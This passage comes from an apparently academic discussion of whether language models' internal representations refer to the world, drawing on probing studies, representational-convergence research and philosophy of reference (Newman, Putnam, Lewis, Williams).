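Two signs of incoherence are treating equivalent situations differently and failing to apply what was learned on one task to a related one. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested for the second sign using planetary orbits. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses and could predict them well, but Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses and also applied to other problems. The researchers trained a model with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions, then tested whether it had learned Newton's law or only how to predict orbits.

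It predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9999. They next trained it further to output the force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies and *r* is the distance between them. A model that already used this law should need few examples to learn the forces. Given 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly.

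The researchers also trained the model on forces in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. They got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include distance. The formulas probably mean little, because such a search returns something for any set of bad predictions. The more informative result is that the same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities as input.

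Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the model received positions. The 2025 team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so nothing in the input indicated that neighbouring bins were close together. In the trained model, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the token vectors with an *R*² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A model can't compute a force that depends on distance without good distances.

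Liu and colleagues then trained models on the coordinates themselves, for simplified orbits around a fixed sun. When a model had access to the last 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse with an *R*² of about 0.998 and the forces with about 0.9. With only two positions, they recovered the forces with about 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9. The model with the longer history seems to have fitted an ellipse and continued it, and it predicted more accurately than the other model.

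These results come from probes, without edits to show that the models used the forces or the ellipses. But they suggest that a model can fail a coherence test for reasons other than disorder. A model that consistently works with ellipses will do badly on a test for Newton's law, as Kepler would have. In such a test, "incoherent" means that the model lacks the particular structure the researchers looked for.

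### Local rules and fractured representations

In the follow-up, Vafa and colleagues returned to Othello. They gave each board position a random label of 0 or 1, trained models on a small number of labelled games, and checked whether the models gave the same answer for two games that reach the same board. A transformer already trained to predict Othello moves gave matching answers at a rate of 0.703, and one without that training at 0.708. A model trained to output the whole board often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true one. They concluded that the models tend to group together boards that allow the same next moves.

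They connect this with a 2024 analysis by the pseudonymous researcher jylin04 and others, who found that a model trained on Othello works by "bags of heuristics" rather than a coherent model of the game. A heuristic here is a rule that covers a small part of the board. An invented example is a rule that marks B4 and C4 as captured when the player has just played A4, the opponent's discs are on B4 and C4, and the player's own disc is on D4. Hundreds of such rules can produce the right board in most games without any general procedure for capturing discs.

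The results of editing Othello-GPT still stand despite this evidence. Local rules describe how the model works out the state of the board, and edits show that later layers depend on that state once the model has computed it. Further training on a new task tests which of the model's internal states the new task comes to rely on. If that is a late state that contains little beyond the legal moves, the model will fail the new task even though an earlier layer represents the board. The findings do count against the stronger claim that the model has a single, general representation of Othello that everything else depends on.

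In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues argue that such disorder may be common and that good performance can hide it. They compared two small networks that draw exactly the same picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing which ones should have offspring. The other was trained by the standard method to reproduce the finished skull. Each network computes a pixel's colour from its position, so the researchers could display every unit's output as an image and see how each network constructed the skull.

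The bred network built the skull from parts that it reused in an orderly way. The trained network had what Kumar and colleagues call a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network handles one concept with several disconnected pieces. "Entangled" means that changing one thing also changes others that should be independent. For example, changing someone's hair colour might also change the leaves behind them. Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that large language models have the same defect. These networks illustrate that hypothesis but can't test it, because each draws only a single picture.

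If the hypothesis is right, a model may have one latitude feature for questions about climate and another for questions about travel, and a probe fitted to one kind of text would find only one of them. Researchers would then need to make a separate claim about what each feature refers to.

None of this shows that incoherent states fail to refer. A visitor's sketch of Manhattan may show streets crossing where they couldn't and still be a sketch of Manhattan, though a bad one. The streets count as misplaced only because the sketch is of Manhattan. Incoherence does weaken one argument for reference, which is that a model's states must be about a place because their structure matches it so well.

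### Agreement between separately trained models

If many separately built and trained models arrange their representations in the same way, one possible explanation is that they have all captured the same world. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that neural networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", whether they learn from text, images or something else. The name refers to Plato's cave, with the training data as the shadows on the wall.

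Comparing a text model with an image model takes some care, because their activations have different lengths and no entries in common. Huh and colleagues compared neighbours instead. They took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions, gave the images to an image model and the captions to a text model, and found each item's 10 nearest neighbours in each model. The alignment score is

score = average over items *i* of |*N*ₐ(*i*) ∩ *N*ᵦ(*i*)| / *k*

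where *N*ₐ(*i*) and *N*ᵦ(*i*) are the sets of neighbours of item *i* in the two models and *k* is 10. If a photograph of the Sphinx and its caption have 2 of their 10 neighbours in common, that item scores 0.2. Unrelated models would average about 0.01.

Huh and colleagues found that better language models aligned better with image models, and that among 78 image models, the more capable ones were more alike. But the highest score they discuss for text and images is 0.16, so the two models agree on fewer than two in ten nearest neighbours. They leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference.

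They also give a mathematical reason to expect convergence. Some training methods teach a network to tell things that occur together from things that don't. Under ideal conditions, the similarity between two of its vectors becomes

*f*(*a*)·*f*(*b*) = log( *p*(*a* | *b*) / *p*(*a*) ) + constant

where *p*(*a* | *b*) is the probability of meeting *a* near *b*. Camels and pyramids appear together more often than chance would predict, so their vectors point in similar directions. Now suppose that every event in the world has exactly one photograph and exactly one description. The photographs then occur together exactly as often as the descriptions do, and both networks end up with the same similarities.

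The argument depends mostly on the assumption that each event has one photograph and one description, which Huh and colleagues acknowledge is false of real images and text. They also remark that an event could be "any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning". The mathematics would be the same if nothing but a list connected the photographs to the descriptions, so it can't show that the shared similarities are about events in the world.

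### Tests of the convergence claim in 2025 and 2026

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some similarity scores rise with the size of the networks, even when the networks have nothing in common. Measures that compare the whole arrangement of activations give unrelated activations a positive score, which grows with the number of entries in each activation. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304, so the deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance.

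To correct for this, they shuffled the pairs so that each image was matched with another image's caption, and recalculated the score many times. They counted only the part of the real score that exceeded nearly all of the shuffled scores. After this correction, the convergence of whole arrangements largely disappeared. Agreement remained on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are.

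Later work disputes how much of the convergence has disappeared. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that agreement extends beyond neighbours to a tree that connects all the items, and weakens as the measure demands more exact distances. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) finds that this tree measure mostly repeats the agreement about each item's single nearest neighbour. It also finds that correcting the score for the best match across layers can itself remove signs of global convergence, and concludes that the question is still open.

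The most damaging test so far, in *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026), used more data. The paper argues that with only 1,024 items, two models may agree on a neighbour because nothing closer is available. When the search covered 15 million items, the agreement score for one pair of text and image models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The image model's nearest neighbour might now be a car seen from the same angle, and the text model's a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of the same kind, two text models or two image models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62.

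Agreement was stable only when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, to 1% of all items. So text and image models agree about broad categories but disagree about which items within them are most alike. Longer captions increased agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words. When Koepke and colleagues judged newer language models by tests of reasoning and knowledge, alignment did not keep rising with ability, although it partly did on the older measures of language prediction.

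### Shared data or a shared world

Even when models agree, the agreement may come from their training data. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, for example, Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard trained seven language models, including GPT-2, Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on the same two collections of Othello games that Li and colleagues had used. When trained on all of the randomly generated games, every model chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, they made errors in 2.8% to 6.2% of cases.

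To compare two models, Yuan and Søgaard looked for a matrix *W* that turns one model's activations, *F*₁, into the other's, *F*₂, by minimizing

‖*WF*₁ − *F*₂‖

In one version, they fitted *W* to 1,000 games for which they knew which activations belonged together. In another, the procedure had to match the activations without known pairs, and they report accuracies of up to 99% for this version. They conclude that the models have learned the layout of the board, and present this as a counterexample to the arguments of Harnad and of Bender and Koller.

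The comparison is good evidence that different networks reach similar solutions. It is much weaker evidence about boards, because *W* connects one model to another without involving a board. The activations also came from the last layer, just before the model chooses a move, where any two models that have learned the same legal moves need similar information. Comparing seven models trained on the same games is much like Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true.

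There is direct evidence that training data and architecture both affect how similar larger models' representations are. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) varied how much training data two models shared while holding the amount of data, the task and the architecture constant. Models became more similar as their data overlapped more. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models using a measure of overall similarity and found a score of 0.864 for untrained networks and 0.612 for trained ones. It attributes much of the agreement to shared architecture, and what remains after training to architecture and the statistics of language. Training may still add agreement despite the lower score, since it could remove one kind of similarity and create another. But a high score between two language models needs to be compared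 with the score for untrained ones before it counts as a discovery about the world.

Agreement between text models and image models is better evidence, because an image model trained only on photographs was not trained on the text. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) relies on this point but accepts that nobody has fully separated shared data from shared structure in the world. The models may agree because dogs cause both photographs of dogs and sentences about dogs, but they may also agree because people choose what to photograph and write about, and sort both by the same categories. Koepke and colleagues find agreement mainly at the level of such categories, where human choices could explain it.

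One way to separate the explanations would be to train an image model on pictures that nobody composed or selected, such as those from automatic cameras in forests. If the similarities it represented between animals still matched those in text models, human habits of photography could not explain the match.

A shared world would explain the agreement even if the states didn't refer to that world. Tree rings and old harvest records agree about which summers were dry because the weather affected both, but the rings are not about the weather in the way the records are. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) makes a related distinction between the claim that models share a structure and the claim that this structure represents the world accurately, and the second doesn't follow from the first.

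### Newman's objection

Suppose a future model passed every test of coherence and agreed perfectly with every other model. Its states would have the same structure as the things they are supposed to be about. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman gave a reason to think this match in structure would establish very little.

Newman was criticizing Bertrand Russell, who had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that science tells us only about the structure of the physical world, not about the nature of the things in it. On this view, we know that physical things stand in some relation or other that has the same structure as our perceptions. Newman replied that any collection with enough members stands in such a relation. Let *R* be a relation among a model's states, and let *f* assign a different thing to each state, in any way at all. Then define a relation *S* among the things by the rule

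*S*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)) holds exactly when *R*(*x*, *y*) holds

*S* has the same structure as *R* because the rule guarantees it. Four ordered states have the same structure as four ordered cities, but also as four teacups if we define the teacups' order to match. If we learn that some relation among the teacups has this structure, we learn only that there are at least four teacups. Russell accepted the point in a letter and admitted he was somewhat ashamed not to have seen it himself.

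Gurnee and Tegmark's result is not trivial in this way, because they specified latitude and longitude beforehand instead of claiming only that *some* relation among places matches the model's states, and the match could have failed on new places. Newman's objection does apply to inferring from the match that the states are about those places, because if matching were enough for reference, the states would refer equally to the teacups.

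### Putnam's permutation of four cities

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, Hilary Putnam argued that even when the right set of objects is given, structure doesn't settle which representation refers to which object. For example, a probe might read the latitudes of four cities from four states of a model, *a* to *d*. The usual interpretation pairs each state with the city whose name produces it. An alternative interpretation pairs each state with the next city instead, and the last state with the first city.

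| State | Probe's reading | Usual city | Reassigned city | "Latitude\*" of the reassigned city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 60 | Oslo | Cairo | 60 |
| *b* | 30 | Cairo | Nairobi | 30 |
| *c* | −1 | Nairobi | Cape Town | −1 |
| *d* | −34 | Cape Town | Oslo | −34 |

The readings put *a* above *b*, *c* and *d*, *b* above *c* and *d*, and *c* above *d*. At first this looks like a mistake. If "above" still means "north of", three of these six relations are now false, because they put Cairo, Nairobi and Cape Town north of Oslo.

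But we can reinterpret the relation along with the cities. We can define latitude\* so that Cairo gets Oslo's latitude, Nairobi gets Cairo's, Cape Town gets Nairobi's, and Oslo gets Cape Town's. One city is north\* of another if its latitude\* is higher. Cairo is north\* of Nairobi because Oslo is north of Cairo, and Cape Town is north\* of Oslo because Nairobi is north of Cape Town. All six relations hold again, and every reading is correct to the degree.

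The same method works for any number of cities and relations. If the model also has states for rivers, temperatures and day length, each gets a starred counterpart. Interventions don't rule out the reinterpretation either. When researchers push state *b* towards *a* and the model describes longer summer days, under the reinterpretation it is describing longer\* days for Nairobi. The reinterpretation changes nothing inside the model, so no test of the model's internals alone can favour one interpretation over the other.

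State *b* may well be about Cairo because it appears when the model reads the name "Cairo". But this argument relies on the state's link to the name and on people's use of the name for a city in Egypt, not on coherence.

### Natural relations, causes and "just more theory"

David Lewis replied that some relations are better candidates for reference than others. Being north of something is a real and fairly simple relation among places, whereas we can define being north\* of something only by going through a list of cities and swapping them. In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), Lewis argued that the world itself contains this difference between natural and unnatural properties, and that a correct interpretation favours the natural ones as far as the rest of the evidence allows. If "above" has to mean a natural relation such as "north of", only the usual assignment of the four cities makes all six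 relations true.

Lewis's appeal to natural properties works well for latitude, but it can't fix reference by itself. The months form a circle in the activations of language models. If we reassign each state to the next month, so that January's state stands for February and December's for January, the months still follow one another in the right order. The relation "is followed by" is just as natural as before, and twelve assignments satisfy it equally well. Choosing among them would require other relations, such as which months have snow. Lewis's view also depends on the controversial claim that the distinction between natural and unnatural properties is objective and that reference follows it. Naturalness also doesn't prevent the same order from matching other things, since four cities in another part of the world can have the same north-south order.

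Another reply is that causal connections determine which mapping is correct. State *b* is connected to Cairo through what people wrote about the city, and it has no such connection to Nairobi. Interpreting *b* as referring to Nairobi preserves the structure but ignores where the state came from.

Putnam replied that this is "just more theory". If we add the sentence "a state refers to whatever causes it in the right way" to our beliefs, its words need an interpretation too. We can let "causes" mean causes\*, a relation that holds between Nairobi and state *b* whenever ordinary causation holds between Cairo and *b*. The new sentence is then also true under the permuted interpretation, so it doesn't rule that interpretation out.

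Lewis and the philosopher Michael Devitt both argued that this misunderstands the proposal. The causal theory holds that determinate reference depends on the causal connection itself, not on our accepting a sentence about it. Similarly, a key opens a particular lock because of its shape, and reinterpreting every word in a description of the key wouldn't change which lock it opens.

Putnam could still ask why this connection, rather than some starred alternative, counts as reference. That is a serious question, but if the permutation argument shows that nothing determines what state *b* refers to, it shows the same about the word "Cairo" in Putnam's books. The argument therefore gives no reason to think that reference is less determinate for a language model's states than for human words.

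The permutation argument also has less force when someone studies a model from the outside. Putnam was asking how speakers could settle what their own language refers to, when anything they might say to settle it belongs to that language. Researchers who ask whether Cairo caused a model's state already use "Cairo" and "caused" to talk about the world, and they can investigate that connection as they would any other. The argument is therefore decisive against treating coherence as sufficient for reference, but much less persuasive as a reason to doubt that anything can refer.

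Another reply, which Williams considers for language models, is to count only the correspondences that a system exploits, those that help explain why it succeeds at its task. This rules out the teacups, because their order doesn't affect how well a model predicts text. It also rules out the permuted latitudes, because if the model does better on questions about daylight because its states are arranged like the latitudes of cities, "latitude\*" adds nothing to the explanation. But the arrangement of place names in the text may explain the model's success just as well as the arrangement of the places.

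## Separating the world from the statistics of text about it

The text-statistics explanation is compatible with the findings that probes can read latitude from a language model and that editing the latitude direction can change the model's answers. According to this explanation, a model's states match patterns in text, such as which words tend to occur near a city's name, and these patterns match the world because people mostly write about places as they are. The states would then match the world only as a by-product of matching the text.

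Suppose a model's states for Cairo and Alexandria are close together. On the statistical explanation, they are close because both names often occur near "Nile", "Arabic" and "pharaoh". The names occur near those words because both cities are in Egypt, but the model would predict text equally well if the same pattern of words had some other cause.

Williams distinguishes the text-statistics explanation from coincidence. If a model's states just happened to match some unrelated set of objects, the match would explain nothing about the model. In the text-statistics explanation, the states match the world reliably and for a reason, but the model's success depends on how they match the text. He adds that the model needn't have memorised its training text, and only needs internal structures that capture how some important groups of words are related.

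### How much of a map word statistics can supply

If the explanation is right, word statistics alone should contain at least a rough map. Barenholtz tested this with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers computed from the words that occur near it in a large collection of text. The probe is applied directly to these vectors, with no network processing the name first.

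Barenholtz represented each of Gurnee and Tegmark's places and historical figures by the average of the vectors of the words in its name, then fitted the same kind of probe they had used. He also tried a version with one vector for each Wikipedia article, computed from the words around links to the article and from the articles it is linked with. The scores below are for names that have an article vector.

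| Source of the vectors | Latitude, *R*² | Longitude, *R*² | Typical error | Year of death, *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Static article vectors | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

The article vectors reach about the same *R*² as Pythia on coordinates, but their typical error is twice as large. They do about as well as Llama-2 on year of death. They have two advantages over the language models. Each vector belongs to one known place or person, while a language model has to infer which one a name refers to. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of the names and coordinates. Barenholtz therefore offers them only as proof that word associations can carry this much information.

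Llama-2's remaining advantage over static vectors doesn't refute the text-statistics explanation either. A language model learns from much more text and can learn associations that depend on context, so it should do better even if it tracks only text statistics.

Barenholtz also looked for the words that indicate a place's location. The vectors for eastern places are closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", those for western places are closer to those for American universities such as "purdue", and those for southern places are closer to the vector for "dengue". A probe can add up many such associations to estimate a place's coordinates, even though none of these words is itself a coordinate.

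One result favours the language models over static vectors. When Barenholtz held out whole historical periods, probes for year of death scored 0.19 on Llama-2-7B, 0.11 on Pythia, and below zero on all the static vectors. The language models seem to have some ordering of eras that these static vectors lack. But the scores are low, and a richer record of word associations might contain the same ordering.

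Researchers sometimes try to rule out word statistics by leaving the word for the tested concept out of their test items. This removes much less than it seems to, because a story about grief still contains words that occur near "grief" elsewhere. Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues, who read emotions from the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, used stories whose writer was told never to name the emotion. Barenholtz used static word vectors to identify the emotion in similar stories about 12 emotions, and was right 41% to 51% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing.

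Even deleting the most direct evidence from the text may change little. Karkada and colleagues took the word counts from English Wikipedia, removed every count of two months' names occurring together, and computed word vectors from the rest. The months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left out May, which is also a common verb.) Their explanation is that many words are seasonal:

*P*(*i*, *j*) = *P*(*i*) *P*(*j*) [1 + *K*(*tᵢ* − *tⱼ*)]

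Here *P*(*i*, *j*) is the probability that words *i* and *j* occur together, *tᵢ* is the time of year most associated with word *i*, and *K* is largest when the two times are close. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". January and February end up side by side because they occur near the same seasonal words, even if they never occur near each other. When the researchers replaced the seasonal words with the numbers "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, they couldn't recover the order of the months.

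Both sides can use this result. It shows that a calendar can come from text in which no sentence relates one month to another, as expected from the text-statistics explanation. But the formula works because a single variable, the time of year, affects thousands of words at once, and a network that compresses those patterns might well come to track the time of year itself.

### When a model exploits a correspondence

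A model's states can match both the text and the world, so Williams asks which match the model exploits. The best-known example of an exploited match is in the rat's hippocampus, where each place cell is most active in one location and cells for adjacent locations strongly excite each other. According to several models of route planning, the rat's brain uses these connections to find a short path to a goal. If so, the match between the connections and the room helps explain why the rat reaches it.

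Williams, drawing on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, holds that a match must meet two conditions to give a state content. The first is causal sensitivity, meaning that the system's processing responds to the internal relation. Suppose neurons differ slightly in colour, and their shades happen to correspond to something in the environment. Nothing in the brain responds to the shades, so they don't represent anything.

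For a language model, the relevant relation might be the step from the state for "France" to the state for "Paris". In some experiments, one vector mapped several countries to their capitals, which Williams takes as some evidence that models respond to this step. He adds that each kind of relation needs its own test. Changing one state and getting a different answer shows that the model responds to that state, but not that it responds to that state's relations to other states.

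The other condition, success relevance, is that the system succeeds because its internal structure matches the target, and would do worse if the match were poorer. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might by chance match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. The frog's brain may well respond to those internal distances, but their match with the asteroids doesn't help the frog catch flies.

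Success is harder to define for a language model, as Williams shows with an invented case in which Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. The news hasn't spread, so most people still complete "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw", and so does a model that nobody has retrained. The model's answer is now wrong if its task is to name capitals, but as good as before if its task is to predict what people write.

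Williams holds that a model's task depends on how engineers trained it. A model trained only on prediction succeeds when it gives probable words, while one trained further on human ratings may have to give true answers to succeed.

Williams argues that a model trained only on prediction could still exploit a match between its representations and the world, because it might use facts about the world to make its predictions. For example, to predict which city a writer who is bad at geography will name as a country's capital, the model might start from the actual capital and adjust for the writer's likely mistake. It might instead rely directly on which names tend to appear together in text. The output could be the same either way, so knowing that the model's task is prediction doesn't settle whether it uses facts about the world or patterns in text.

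### An experiment with ten countries

Williams proposes an experiment to settle it, which depends on cases where the world and the text differ. The capital of Australia is Canberra, but "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney". Similarly, "Nigeria" probably occurs more often with "Lagos" than with the capital, Abuja. The experiment would go as follows:

1. Choose countries and count how often each occurs with its capital and with other cities.
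2. Find a layer where the arrangement of countries and cities affects the model's output.
3. Edit the activations so that the arrangement matches the real capitals more closely, and measure the model's performance.
4. Start again from the unedited model and make an edit of the same size, this time towards the cities that occur most often with each country.
5. Compare the two effects.

Loosening each match instead of tightening it gives a further check, since loosening the one that the model exploits should do more harm.

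The numbers in the next table are invented. They give the change, in percentage points, in the probability that a model trained only on prediction assigns to the actual next word in new sentences about each country. The cities in the third column are guesses that researchers would have to check by counting.

| Country | Capital | City most often named with it | Edit towards capitals | Edit towards frequent pairs |
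|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Canberra | Sydney | +9 | −6 |
| Nigeria | Abuja | Lagos | +7 | −4 |
| Turkey | Ankara | Istanbul | +8 | −7 |
| Canada | Ottawa | Toronto | +5 | −3 |
| Morocco | Rabat | Casablanca | +6 | −5 |
| France | Paris | Paris | +2 | +2 |
| Egypt | Cairo | Cairo | +1 | +1 |
| Japan | Tokyo | Tokyo | +2 | +2 |
| Kenya | Nairobi | Nairobi | +3 | +3 |
| Peru | Lima | Lima | +2 | +2 |

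For France, Egypt, Japan, Kenya and Peru, the two edits have the same target, so results from these countries can't favour either account. Including them halves the gap between the edits' average effects, from 12 points (+7 and −5) over the five countries where the cities differ to 6 points (+4.5 and −1.5) over all ten.

Those five countries could also have given other results, again with invented averages:

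| Edit towards capitals | Edit towards frequent pairs | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| +7 | −5 | The model exploits the match with real capitals |
| −4 | +6 | The model exploits the match with frequent pairs |
| +5 | +5 | Undecided: the model may use both, or the edits may help for another reason |
| −20 | −20 | Undecided: the edits probably damaged the activations |
| 0 | 0 | Undecided: the model may not use this arrangement at this layer |

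Even a clear result could mislead, because an edit towards Canberra may only make the word "Canberra" more likely, as with the edits to spatial relations. The test sentences should therefore depend on which city is the capital without naming it. For example, many embassies in Australia are near Lake Burley Griffin, but a model that represents Sydney as the capital might put them near the harbour.

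A more serious problem is that "the statistics of text" can mean several things. "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", but the phrase "the capital of Australia is" surely continues with "Canberra" more often. A model that tracked only such continuations would also do better after the edit towards capitals. The experiment can therefore be evidence against the view that models track which names occur together, but not against the view that they track how whole phrases continue.

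The Kraków case doesn't show whether the model's states track the world or text about it, even though the phrases in that case are out of date. An edit that makes the model say "Kraków" will lower its score if researchers score it on predicting text, and raise its score if they score it on truth. Both results would occur regardless of what the states had been tracking.

### Moving cities inside GPT-Neo

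Williams discusses a real experiment, from *More than Correlation*, that partly separates the world from the statistics of text about it. The researchers fitted a probe for the locations of cities to GPT-Neo, a text-only model with 1.3 billion parameters. They gave the model a city's name and district followed by "is located in the country of", and took the activation for the last token of the city's name at the twelfth layer. They changed this activation in 80 small steps to move the probe's reading closer to the city's true location. In a separate run, they moved the reading farther away. They then let the later layers finish the sentence.

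| Measure | Moved closer | Moved farther away |
|---|---|---|
| Correct country is the top prediction | up 0.18 percentage points | down to nearly zero |
| Correct country is in the top five | up 0.35 percentage points | down to nearly zero |
| Average score (logit) of the correct country | +0.0118 | −9.25 |

A logit is the number that a model turns into a word's probability. If the other words' logits stay the same, adding 0.0118 to a word's logit raises its odds by about 1%, and subtracting 9.25 divides them by about 10,000.

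The paper suggests that moving cities closer to their true locations helped so little because the model was already doing nearly as well as it could. The asymmetry may also come from the method. Steps towards the true location end when the probe's error reaches zero, but steps away from it have no such limit and may produce an activation unlike any the model normally computes. Accuracy would then collapse even if the model didn't use location.

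A comparison with random changes of the same size would help rule this out. The paper reports a test with random noise only for a different task, in which the researchers trained a separate classifier to name the country from GPT-Neo's last layer. Noise made no difference to that classifier, while moving cities farther away made it less accurate.

In a more informative edit on the classifier task, the researchers pushed Tokyo's activation towards the location of Buenos Aires. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, though not by enough to change the classifier's answer. Random damage to the activation would be unlikely to produce this pattern. But the text-statistics explanation predicts the same shift, since an activation closer to that of Buenos Aires is probably also closer to the words that occur near Argentine cities.

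Williams makes two criticisms of the experiment. First, the researchers scored GPT-Neo's answers against the true countries, but he holds that the model succeeds when it gives probable words, because it was not trained on human ratings. Second, they changed only the match with real locations and did not compare this with changing the match with patterns in text.

The scoring probably matters little here, because people who name a city's country usually get it right. The missing comparison matters much more. The researchers compared two targets for their edits, plain coordinates and distances over the Earth's curved surface. Using distances raised the accuracy of a classifier built on DeBERTa-v2 by 2.5 percentage points, which they took as a sign that the model had learned the Earth's real geometry. But both targets were maps, so the result doesn't show how an arrangement based on word counts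 would have done.

### Rare facts, changed facts and facts that no document states

The text-statistics explanation suggests that a model's internal structure should depend on how often the text mentions something. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, tested a version of this on 25 factual relations, such as which instrument a musician plays. For each relation, they fitted a single formula

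*o* ≈ *Ws* + *b*

where *s* is the model's state for the subject, such as Miles Davis, and *o* is the later state from which it predicts the object, "trumpet". They then used the formula to edit the subject's state so that the model would predict another musician's instrument, such as the guitar, and recorded how often this worked.

The edits worked better for relations whose subjects and objects occurred together more often in the training text, with a correlation of 0.82. The correlation with how often the subjects occurred was weaker, at 0.66. In OLMo-7B, the formula worked almost perfectly once the pairs in a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times on average, whether those occurrences came early or late in training. The number was about 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B.

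There is good evidence that frequency in text affects whether a model develops a simple internal structure for a relation, but this doesn't show that the structure is only about text. Someone who learns geography from books will also know less about places the books rarely mention. Rare facts would be harder for a model whether its representations refer to the world or only to text, so we can't use rarity alone to decide between the two accounts.

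Facts that have changed offer a better contrast, because text written before the change can outnumber text written after it. In 2019, Burundi moved its political capital from Bujumbura to Gitega. A large text collection will probably still connect the country's government with Bujumbura much more often than with Gitega. If a model trained on that collection has internal states that fit Gitega as the capital, it isn't simply following the more frequent association.

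A model that names Gitega as Burundi's capital might still be following phrases in which "2019" or "new capital" occurs near "Gitega". Researchers could ask about consequences that few documents state, such as whether a minister in the capital can see Lake Tanganyika from the office. Bujumbura, the former capital, is on the lake, and Gitega is not. If a single edit to the model's internal representation of the capital changed many such answers together, the model would seem to be using one fact instead of many separate phrases.

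The most direct test uses facts that no document states. Researchers could invent a town and train a model on separate documents, each giving only the town's distance from one known city, such as Cairo, Athens or Istanbul. They could then apply a probe fitted to the locations of real places, or ask the model which sea is nearest to the town. They could also train a second copy of the model on the same documents with different distances.

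The same names occur together in both sets of documents. If the model tracks only which names occur together, its state for the town should be about the same in both copies. If it works out positions, the state should change, and the probe's reading should move to the place the new distances imply. Such a move would be hard to explain by word associations. But the model would have worked out the position from numbers in the text, and the town doesn't exist, so the state could not refer to a real place.

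### Whether tracking places is the best way to predict text

Opponents of the text-statistics explanation can reply that it offers a false choice between modelling text and representing the world. If the positions of cities shape what people write, tracking those positions may be the best way to predict the text. A model could learn a separate pattern for each of the 499,500 pairs among 1,000 cities, or it could store each city's latitude and longitude, 2,000 numbers in all, and calculate the distances. The same coordinates would help it predict text about flight times, sunsets and climate. Because training rewards better predictions and a network has limited capacity, the network may learn the more compact solution.

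The theorem by Liu and colleagues about the hidden concepts behind a text gives this reply some mathematical support. It starts from the equation

*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*y* | *c*) *p*(*c* | *x*)

where *x* is the text so far, *y* is the next word, and the sum runs over every combination of concepts *c*. To predict the next word, one can first work out which concepts probably lie behind the text and then which words those concepts make likely. In the theorem, a trained model's activations reflect the probabilities of these concepts.

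The theorem assumes enough data, a sufficiently flexible model and text that nearly determines the concepts. If two arrangements of the world would produce the same text, a model trained only on that text cannot learn which arrangement is real, however much of it there is. Actual networks may also learn something less compact than a map, as the local rules in Othello models show. A city's country is enough to predict most sentences about the city, and the probes on Llama-2-7B mostly recovered country.

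The reply also leaves open what a model should track when the text is wrong. Suppose every guidebook places Aswan 100 kilometres too far north. If guidebooks are the only source, the coordinates that best predict the text will contain the mistake, and a model that tracks them will also place Aswan too far north. But the training text may also include railway timetables and tables of sunset times, which depend on where Aswan is. A model that uses one position to predict all of these might do better with the true one, and its state would then match the world more closely than the guidebooks do.

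## Testing whether an internal state can be wrong

Suppose a model's internal state places Aswan 100 kilometres too far north, as the guidebooks in its training text do. The state is wrong if it represents Aswan's actual position, but right if it represents the position that the guidebooks give. A probe returns the same reading either way. Anyone who claims that the state refers to the city has to explain why the first interpretation is correct.

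The information a state carries can't explain what would make the state wrong. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the examples of smoke, which carries information about fire, and thermometers, which carry information about temperature. The philosopher Fred Dretske used the word "information" so strictly that smoke carries the information that there is a fire only when there is one. As the paper notes, a state that represented only what it carried information about in this sense could never misrepresent anything. Correlation is looser, because smoke can correlate with fire and still sometimes come from a smoke machine. But the correlation gives no reason to count the machine's smoke as a mistake rather than an exception to the pattern.

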